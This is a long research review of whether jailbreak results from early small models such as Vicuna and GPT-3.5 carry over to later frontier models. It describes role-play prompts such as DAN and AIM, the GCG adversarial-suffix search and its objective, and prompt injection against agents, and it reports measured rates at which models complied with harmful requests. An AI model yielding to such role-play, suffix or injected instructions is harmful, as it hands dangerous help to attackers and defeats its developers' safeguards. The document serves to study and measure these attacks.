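# Do jailbreak findings from small early models hold for later frontier systems?

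## What a jailbreak finding claims and how it goes out of date

A large language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the model able to do many things its developer does not want it to do for the public, such as drafting a phishing email or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers then train the model further, using the preferences of human raters or feedback from another AI system, until it refuses harmful requests. This safety training leaves the underlying abilities mostly intact. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets the model to answer a harmful request anyway.

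People began trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and researchers then began studying them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a curated collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024. Much of that work tested models that are now small, old or both. Whether its results hold for the systems of 2025 and 2026 depends on exactly what each paper found, and two papers with the same headline percentage may have found different things.

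Early jailbreak researchers chose their models for practical reasons. Some attacks are white-box, meaning that they need a model's internals, which companies keep private for their commercial systems. The automatic search that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* is white-box, so they ran it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Vicuna was the obvious candidate. In the announcement *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS put the training cost of the 13-billion-parameter version at about $300 and said it was built from some 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. LMSYS also warned that the model had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety". Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat was about as small but refused far more often. When Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) sent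 both models 100 harmless requests in *JailbreakBench*, Vicuna refused 9% and Llama-2 more than 60%. Researchers used GPT-3.5 for black-box attacks, which need only a model's responses, and OpenAI kept dated versions of it available for comparison. A benchmark study from October 2026, discussed below, still used Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B as two of its three targets.

### What a success rate measures

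Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to answer. Fang and colleagues write it as a function of the set of requests, the target model, the judge that decides what counts as an answer, and the protocol, which includes how many tries each request gets.

Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a model, once each, with the same attack. A careful human reader finds real help in 15 of the replies, so the attack's success rate is 15%.

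- Change the judge. A word list that counts every reply without a phrase like "I can't" also lets through 25 rambling or off-topic replies, and the rate is 40%.
- Change the protocol. The human reader returns, but each request now gets ten tries and one success is enough. If every try has an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.15)^10, or about 80%.
- Change the requests. With one try again, the researcher swaps 20 of the requests that failed for questions so mild that the model answers them all. The rate is 35%.
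- Change the target model, and the rate could be nearly anything.

The attack is the same throughout.

Published jailbreak scores can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Translating requests into less common languages scored 96.0% with a word list as judge and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The attack ranked first of the eight with the word list and last with the language model. The team read 50 of the Vicuna replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already found that word matching overshot human ratings across 17 jailbreaks, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

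Better judges have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of which was an open refusal. Human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judging method reported. The best of the six judges wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed replies as successes.

A judge can also be wrong more often about one model than about another, which can distort comparisons between old and new models. The comparison can mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models both give way to jailbreaks half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Its errors lean towards false alarms on one model and misses on the other,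 so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that one model was safer.

The number of times a test asks each question can greatly change its result. *JailbreakRadar*, a large comparison of attacks, reported that Llama-2-7B-chat answered 31% of the 160 test requests when asked once with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model the same questions 50 times each, counted a request as answered if any reply passed, and got 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in *JailbreakRadar* had scored 88%. The two teams' judges were not identical, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a good part of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts rather than the design of the attacks.

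The starting figure of 31% is also questionable, because many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests filed under political activities.

A product name is not enough to identify the target model, because the provider can change the model behind it. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reports a test of a popular role-play prompt known as AIM on two versions of GPT-4. With this prompt, the March 2023 version gave direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions and the June version to 31%. GPT-3.5 went only from 100% to 96% over the same months. According to *JailbreakRadar* (2024), providers often make such changes without release notes. A paper that reports testing "GPT-4" without giving a version has therefore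 left out one of the four choices. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of security research on language models, calls this common fault "model ambiguity".

Researchers still had no settled standard for measuring jailbreak success in October 2026, when *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) set out a full procedure as a reference for later evaluations. Until most studies use a similar procedure, a difference between a 2023 success rate and a 2026 success rate is weak evidence of change unless the same people measured both in the same way.

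### Two proposed causes

Success rates show that jailbreaks happen but don't explain why. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation. It proposed two causes and built attacks based on each to see whether they worked.

They called the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. An attacker writes a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. Once the model has begun to answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 8 of 32 harmful requests when instructed not to use the usual wording of a refusal. It gave none when those instructions were reversed, which suggests that the content of the instructions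 mattered, not just the extra text.

The second cause, mismatched generalization, is that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. Pretraining draws on a vast range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and gave unclear or off-topic replies to 91%, apparently because it could not read the code.

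The two causes lead to different expectations about later models. If jailbreaks work because the objectives developers train for compete, more data or a larger model will not fix the problem. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the same jailbreak principles had worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although particular prompts needed changing. If jailbreaks work because safety training doesn't cover all of a model's abilities, later models can be more vulnerable, since safety training has to cover each new ability too. In that case, tests on a small early model may understate the risk in later ones.

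Both causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly. Nearly any jailbreak can also be assigned to either cause after the fact, so tests like the one with the inverted instructions are stronger evidence than the classification. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) continues work on the second cause, starting from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. The 2023 results also suggest this, since combined attacks worked best on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

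### Prompt, method and weakness

A jailbreak paper may report a particular prompt that works, a method for making such prompts, or a weakness in how developers train models. Anyone can rerun a method on a new model, and many methods could exploit the same weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues formally distinguish the first two. They define an attack instance as one transformation of a request, and a jailbreaking method as a process that produces such transformations. The two causes above are candidates for the training weakness.

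Findings about specific prompts are the least likely to hold for other models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested. A prompt that was reliable on one model carried over more often to models built on the same base model than to others, which is a reason for caution about any result from Vicuna alone.

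Another problem with saved prompts is that researchers keep the ones that worked, and some of those will have worked only narrowly. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) makes this argument about a setting that few papers mention, the date in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). A prompt that succeeded under one date may have been so close to the boundary between answering and refusing that the model refuses it under another date. A collection of old successes should therefore do somewhat worse on almost any retest, even if no developer has patched anything.

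A jailbreak method can keep working after its old prompts become less effective. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), the success rate of hand-written prompts fell from 77.2% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 51.3% on the November version, while a method that wrote new prompts for each version stayed above 80%. A weakness can also remain after a particular method stops working. Claude v1.3 refused all 32 harmful requests when Wei and colleagues used role-play, and Anthropic seems to have trained it specifically against role-play attacks. But at least one of their other attacks succeeded for each request.

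The order can also be reversed. If developers find a kind of training that removes a weakness from all their new models, prompts written for an older open-weight model will still work on it, because people have copies on their own machines that developers can't update.

Claims about what jailbreaks do to a model can also go out of date. Souly and colleagues reported in 2024 that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a successful attacker often got a poor answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reports the opposite.

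### Four outcomes

The following sections group jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism into attack families. On later models, each family had one of four outcomes, or its outcome varied by model.

- Kept working: later models still give way, perhaps to new prompts made by the same method.
- Patched: the attack worked on a model, and stopped working after the developer changed the model or the filters around it.
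- Worked only on weak models: the attack succeeded on models with little safety training and never did well on better-defended ones.
- Needed a strong model: the attack failed on early or small models because they could not follow it, and began to work when models became more capable.

"Weak" in the third outcome refers to safety training, and "strong" in the fourth refers to ability. Both often increase with model size, but Llama-2-7B-chat is small and refuses often. *JailMeter* (2026) re-evaluated eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found both effects. Success rates fell overall on newer models, most clearly within a single model family, but larger models were better at carrying out complicated prompts, which could make them more exposed.

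A single test can't tell the outcomes apart. In 2024, Chao and colleagues found that the AIM prompt succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna-13B and on none to Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the requests that Wei and colleagues sent with AIM in 2023, so a patch probably explains its later zero, as Chao and colleagues also thought. Llama-2 has no such earlier success, so its zero fits the third outcome better.

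A developer can stop a famous prompt by training the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the wording, so a patch of this kind is poor evidence that the underlying weakness has gone. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts collected from online communities, took prompts that had stopped working on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and replaced the harmful request with a sum, 1 + 1. The model still refused, most likely because of the text around the request, since nothing harmful remained. Three other prompts from the same collection still succeeded on more than 80% of requests.

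The JailbreakBench results fit this reading. AIM never succeeded against the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested there, but an attack that adjusts its prompt by repeated trial against the target succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 78% on GPT-4. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.1, a much newer model, where AIM never succeeded and another attack succeeded 94% of the time.

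## Role-play prompts shared online

In December 2022 a college student posted a prompt for ChatGPT on Reddit. It told the chatbot to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow the usual rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that the post rose to the top of the ChatGPT forum, and that within days some users found that the chatbot refused certain questions even in character. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game that penalised the character for refusing.

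Users suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes. The company declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative said in *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) that the jailbreakers were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails, because every public prompt gave the company an example to train against.

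Role-play is an example of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, because the model can refuse only by dropping the character it was told to play.

Early in 2023, Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could add prompts, try those of others and vote on how well they worked. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that one of the site's prompts, which asked for an evil confidant, got lock-picking instructions from the original ChatGPT model but seemed to work only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. Other users kept their prompts off public sites, and some on the chat platform Discord asked one another not to pass prompts on, so that OpenAI would not notice them. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

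### The prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

That last detail comes from *Do Anything Now*, the largest study of these communities. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

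The team sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. Most groups had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups circulated for 208 days on average, and the group that included DAN stopped spreading after October 2023.

Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 larger groups and tried them on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy told its models not to answer, asking each question five times. They counted an attempt as successful only if the reply answered the question. People had written these prompts mainly for GPT-3.5, yet the average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 65.6% on Vicuna-7B. A researcher who tested these prompts only on Vicuna in the spring of 2023 would therefore have had a good estimate of their average success rate on GPT-4, the frontier model at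 the time.

Many of the questions were mild, and the models answered more than 40% of them without a jailbreak. The effect of the jailbreak prompts is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where they raised the share GPT-4 answered from 1.3% to 54.4% and the share Vicuna answered from 6.7% to 52.6%.

The results for small and large models later diverged because OpenAI kept changing its models while downloaded copies of Vicuna stayed the same. Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5, and Kazuhiro Takemoto's *All in How You Ask for It* used the same questions and versions.

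| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak (*Do Anything Now*) | Average of 55 prompts (*Do Anything Now*) | Best prompt (*Do Anything Now*) | At least one of 24 prompts works (*All in How You Ask for It*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 77.2% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 66.1% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 51.3% |

In November the model answered 41.6% of the questions when they were asked plainly, but an average of only 10.3% when they were put inside one of the 55 jailbreak prompts. The rate for plain questions had hardly changed, so general caution can't explain the difference. OpenAI had evidently found a way to recognise the prompts themselves, as the refused sum in the previous section also suggests.

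The recognition was inconsistent. Three prompts still scored above 80%, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, and all three belonged to the smaller groups. But the average score for a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups also fell, from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, so being little known gave a prompt little protection by itself. Rewording helped more. Small changes to the best prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the team usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on a prompt's old score.

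Takemoto's figures fall less steeply, mainly because he counted a question as answered if any of 24 hand-written prompts worked. The 51.3% that remained in November also came largely from the milder questions. At least one prompt succeeded on every request for a legal opinion, but only on 6.7% of the questions about fraud. On a second set of 50 requests that were more plainly harmful, the hand-written prompts scored 8% on the November GPT-3.5, 2% on the November GPT-4 and 58% on Google's Gemini-Pro. Age alone therefore doesn't explain why the prompts failed on models from OpenAI, which had been the main target, since they still worked on a competitor's model.

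Takemoto's method writes new prompts for each version of GPT-3.5 without asking the model to play a character, and its success rate stayed above 80% throughout. This shows that GPT-3.5 remained open to other ways of asking after OpenAI's changes. It does not show that role-play still worked, and it leaves open whether new role-play prompts would have done as well.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (now titled *JailbreakRadar*), a third group, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), reran their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, GPT-3.5 changed from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Every attack except PAIR, which rewrites its prompt for each target, then became less effective, and the hand-written role-play prompts lost most of their effect. Results barely changed on GPT-4, which remained the June 2023 version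 throughout.

The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that jailbreaks stop working when the version changes, rather than simply as time passes. The same prompt could therefore work for some users and fail for others at the same time. In December 2023, users who requested the November version of GPT-3.5 by its full name got a model that refused most of these prompts, while those who used the general name still got the June version, on which most of them worked.

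### How quickly one prompt replaced another

If OpenAI was blocking individual prompts, users had a reason to keep moving to new ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast users switched. They recovered 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat from February to December 2023 and used the votes on 76 prompts to simulate which ones people would have used each day. Half of the simulated choices favoured prompts with the most votes overall, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. In the simulation, one prompt after another came to dominate the daily sample.

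The team then trained a detector on the first month of data, which combined this sample with real prompts from Shen's collection and ordinary conversations. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is a serious decline for a company that screens millions of messages, but the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks even though it had been trained on none written after the first month. The favourite prompts changed much faster than their style did. Piet and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, and a detector that they retrained every week on its own past decisions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks.

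The simulated part of the data probably overstates how much was new, because the team dated each prompt from the day its votes peaked, not the day someone wrote it. According to Shen and colleagues, Jailbreak Chat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, so some of the prompts with later dates must have been older ones that became popular later. Some prompts also lasted a long time. Of the five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

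Piet and colleagues discarded more than a third of the entries they examined from Shen's collection because these were long stories written to draw out explicit content and could not be reused for other requests. Role-play as a jailbreak is hard to separate from role-play for its own sake. Shen and colleagues had already noticed that most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories. A developer can block DAN with little effect on other users, but blocking all role-play would remove a popular and mostly harmless use of the product.

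### Role-play on the models of 2025 and 2026

Failure First, a research programme on AI safety failures, tested DAN-era prompts on much newer models in a pilot called Jailbreak Archaeology. The benchmark has 64 scenarios built on techniques from 2022 to 2025, and 17 of them use DAN-style characters. GPT-5.2 Codex, OpenAI's coding model, gave no harmful answers to the 64 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost none. Two small open-weight models each received five of the DAN scenarios. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, refused all five. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters complied with three, although Failure First describes the one reply it published as vague and largely inaccurate.

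The pilot is weak evidence by itself. It has no named authors, and it tested each combination of model and technique on 5 to 17 scenarios. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and none out of 17 with a rate of up to about 20%. Other language models judged the replies from GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. Anthropic's filters also stopped 18 of the 64 scenarios before they reached Claude, so part of that result reflects the filters rather than the model.

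A far larger test of frontier models supports the same conclusion. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts on each of the two models, using fixed disguises for harmful requests, including role-play. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judges agreed that the reply was harmful. By that standard, 80 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). These figures combine all the disguises, so they don't give a separate rate for role-play, but they make it unlikely that any ready-made prompt works reliably.

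The same study suggests that such gains may not be permanent. Single persuasive messages, sent without follow-up, succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. The study does not report results for the fixed disguises on Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether resistance to those also fell.

Old prompts still work some of the time outside the best-defended commercial systems. *ForgeDAN* (2025) used hand-written DAN prompts as a baseline on four models, including the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Success rates ranged from 4.42% to 40.96%, although DAN had been publicly available to model developers for almost three years.

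The best evidence on whether developers made models resistant to role-play in general, or only to its famous examples, comes from two studies of the same small model. Chu and colleagues found that AIM, the role-play prompt discussed in the previous section, succeeded on none of their requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B, a model of about the same size. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026) tested four other role-play framings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three more open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Role-play sharply reduced refusals in all four models. A model that doesn't refuse may still not give a useful answer, but Llama 3.1's parameters were fixed at release, so an update can't explain the different results, and its immunity to AIM did not extend to other role-play prompts.

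There is some sign of this on stronger models too. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of language models used in education, compared role-play with four other kinds of jailbreak on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini 2.5 series. Role-play was generally the most effective, although psychological pressure on the model also did well against several of them. This suggests that role-play had not become an especially weak approach by early 2026. However, the ranking doesn't show how often any of the attacks worked, and safety in a tutoring product is not quite the same as refusing to help with a weapon.

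OpenAI, then, patched a set of prompts in 2023. The November version of GPT-3.5 could be jailbroken again with small changes of wording, which is hard to explain if OpenAI had removed the underlying weakness. Role-play kept working on small open-weight models until at least August 2026. On Anthropic's mid-2026 models, fixed disguises of every kind had almost stopped working, and a blocklist of famous prompts would not easily explain such a broad result. Either better safety training or better filters could have produced it, and the published success rates do not separate their effects.

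## Meaningless suffixes found by search on small open models

People wrote the role-play prompts of 2023 by hand, and a reader can usually see the idea behind them. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a way to find jailbreaks by computer search. The search produces a short string of word fragments and punctuation, mostly nonsense to a human reader, which the attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. The team built these suffixes on Vicuna and a few similar models, then found that they often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. This is probably the best-known claim that a jailbreak found on a small model also works on large ones.

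### How the search works

Zou and colleagues named the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It relies on the fact that a model that has begun to answer usually carries on, a tendency Wei and colleagues had also described. GCG therefore searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, rather than for a particular harmful answer. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the agreeing opening, GCG tries to minimize −log p(y | x, s), which is the same as maximizing the probability of y.

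The search is difficult because it can't change text gradually. It has to swap whole tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Trying every possible swap would take hundreds of thousands of model runs at each step. GCG narrows the choice with a gradient, which estimates how much each swap would raise or lower the probability of the agreeing opening. It tests a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

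GCG is a white-box attack because it computes a gradient by working backwards through all of the model's internal calculations. To attack a closed commercial model, an attacker has to build the suffix on another model and hope it transfers.

To make the suffixes more general, Zou and colleagues searched for one string that worked on 25 requests and, for the transfer tests, on several models at once. A suffix built on Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new requests to that model, and one built on Llama-2-7B-chat worked on 84%. AutoPrompt, an older search method, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2, so tests on Vicuna alone would not have shown that the new method was better.

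### The commercial models of 2023

For the transfer tests, the team built two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on a mixture of Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of small open chat models. They joined the three to make a fourth, then sent 388 harmful requests to five commercial models.

| | GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | PaLM-2 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
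| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| At least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the figures in the last row, where the attacker gets four chances at every request. (The paper's text also gives slightly higher figures for the two OpenAI models, 87.9% and 53.6%.) PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, had a further disadvantage because the team sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. A single suffix typically worked on about a third of requests to the vulnerable models, which is still remarkable for a string that nobody had tuned on those models.

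Claude 2 was the exception, complying with 2.1% of requests, or about eight of the 388. Zou and colleagues thought that a filter in Claude's chat interface might have lowered the success rate, and they got Claude 2 to comply in at least one further case by combining a suffix with manual preparation. They also noticed that GPT-4 complied less often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 less often than Claude Instant 1, which might mean that newer models were becoming more robust. But they cautioned that Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it might simply have been a better stand-in for GPT-3.5 than for the other models.

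### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open-weight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They built three new suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models. They judged responses with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of a list of refusal phrases. They reported how much each suffix raised the success rate, so that requests a model would have answered anyway were not credited to the suffix.

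The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those built only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat and one version of Starling-7B. Building the suffixes on better-defended models did not improve transfer. Those built on Llama-2-7B-chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

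The most resistant models, Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven, including Vicuna, had not had this kind of safety training and had learned mainly from examples of good answers.

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers written by Llama-2-7B-chat. The fine-tuned model refused plain harmful requests almost as well as the chat model. Across five sets of these requests, it gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, compared with none for the chat model. But GCG reached high success rates on the fine-tuned model within the first few steps of its search, while the chat model was much slower and harder to break. A model can therefore refuse direct harmful requests and still have very little resistance to an automated search. This is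 a serious problem for any study that relies on Vicuna, which, unlike most commercial models of the time, had not gone through preference training.

Preference training doesn't fully explain which models resisted. OpenChat-3.5 had not had it and still resisted some of the suffixes. GPT-3.5 had, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it when they used a word list to judge responses, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. The tests also gave Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat standing instructions to be safe, while Vicuna and Guanaco got a more neutral description of a helpful assistant. Those instructions may account for part of the gap, but not all of it, since Gemma resisted without any.

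Luck also plays a larger part in GCG than the original figures suggest. Meade and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7B-chat experiment with the original word-list scoring. The best of their three suffixes worked on 59.7% of new requests and the average was 38.0%, compared with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported. They conclude from this that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably, though they don't claim that such suffixes can't exist. They recommend that researchers state how many times they ran a search and how often it worked.

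### Larger and newer models

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, published two years after the original paper, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the search directly on three open-weight models of very different sizes. They checked the replies against a list of refusal phrases and, separately, had GPT-4o judge whether the content was harmful.

On standard harmful requests, scoring by the word list gave success rates of 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% for Llama-3.2-1B, while scoring by GPT-4o gave 62.6% and 39.9%. The word list was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, because the model rarely used the usual refusal phrases. GPT-4o scored only 4.0% of attempts on that model as successful. By GPT-4o's scoring, requests for harmful code succeeded more often on all three models, but still only 12.3% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B.

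The gap between the two judges matters for the 2023 results too. According to Meade and colleagues, the original study also scored replies by looking for refusal phrases. The 86.6% success rate on GPT-3.5 therefore probably includes some replies that neither refused nor helped, but tests on other models can't show how many.

Tan and colleagues concluded that GCG becomes less effective as models get larger. Their figures fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the three models come from different companies that trained them differently, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. To save computing power, the team also limited how long and how widely they searched, which could matter more on a large model. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, likewise found that larger models resisted while smaller ones did not, and gave the same warning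 about limited computing power.

None of these searches provides much evidence about transfer to frontier models. The best recent evidence comes from a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied this attack in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, using AI agents, which can read emails, make payments or book travel for a user. They used GCG to find strings of tokens that, placed around the hidden instruction, made Qwen3-4B more likely to follow it. They built some strings for a single task and others for many tasks at once, then tried them on seven other models.

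| Target model | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search ran) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

The strings kept much of their effect on a Qwen model almost sixty times as large as the one they came from, but had almost no effect on most models from other companies. In this test, whether the target was related to the source model mattered much more than the target's size. This agrees with the finding in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that prompts carry over best between models built on the same base.

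These percentages are for injected instructions, not requests typed into a chat. Resisting an injection requires recognising whose instructions to follow, whereas resisting a jailbreak requires recognising that a request is harmful, and developers may train models to do one better than the other. The test also covered only 20 combinations of user task and hidden instruction, all chosen because the strings had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, so the rates within the Qwen family are higher than an average attacker should expect.

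Low transfer to GPT-5 also reflects how hard GPT-5 was to attack by any method. A different method that Hofer and colleagues aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded in only about 5% of attempts, and a string from Qwen3-4B could hardly have done much better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so their results are only indirect evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

### Why a suffix transfers at all

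Surprisingly, a nonsense string fitted to one model can work on another. The leading explanation is that different models learn to represent text internally in similar ways, so an input that misleads one also misleads the other.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found which other prompts each model represented most similarly, then checked how closely the two models' results matched. They also ran 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests, sampling ten replies to each from every model.

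None of the 380 pairings of a source model with a target model combined high similarity with weak transfer, though some dissimilar models also shared many weaknesses. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which gives some reason to think that it isn't limited to small models.

The transfer score in that result measures only whether the jailbreaks that were strongest on the source model were also the most likely to succeed on the target. Two models can score well even if only a few jailbreaks work on the target, as long as those few were the strongest on the source. The finding therefore helps predict which jailbreaks will carry over, but is much less useful for predicting how many will. Also, most of the 33 kinds of jailbreak were not suffixes.

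In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and looked for what distinguished the ones that worked on new requests. Their measurements use the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and its average activity on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

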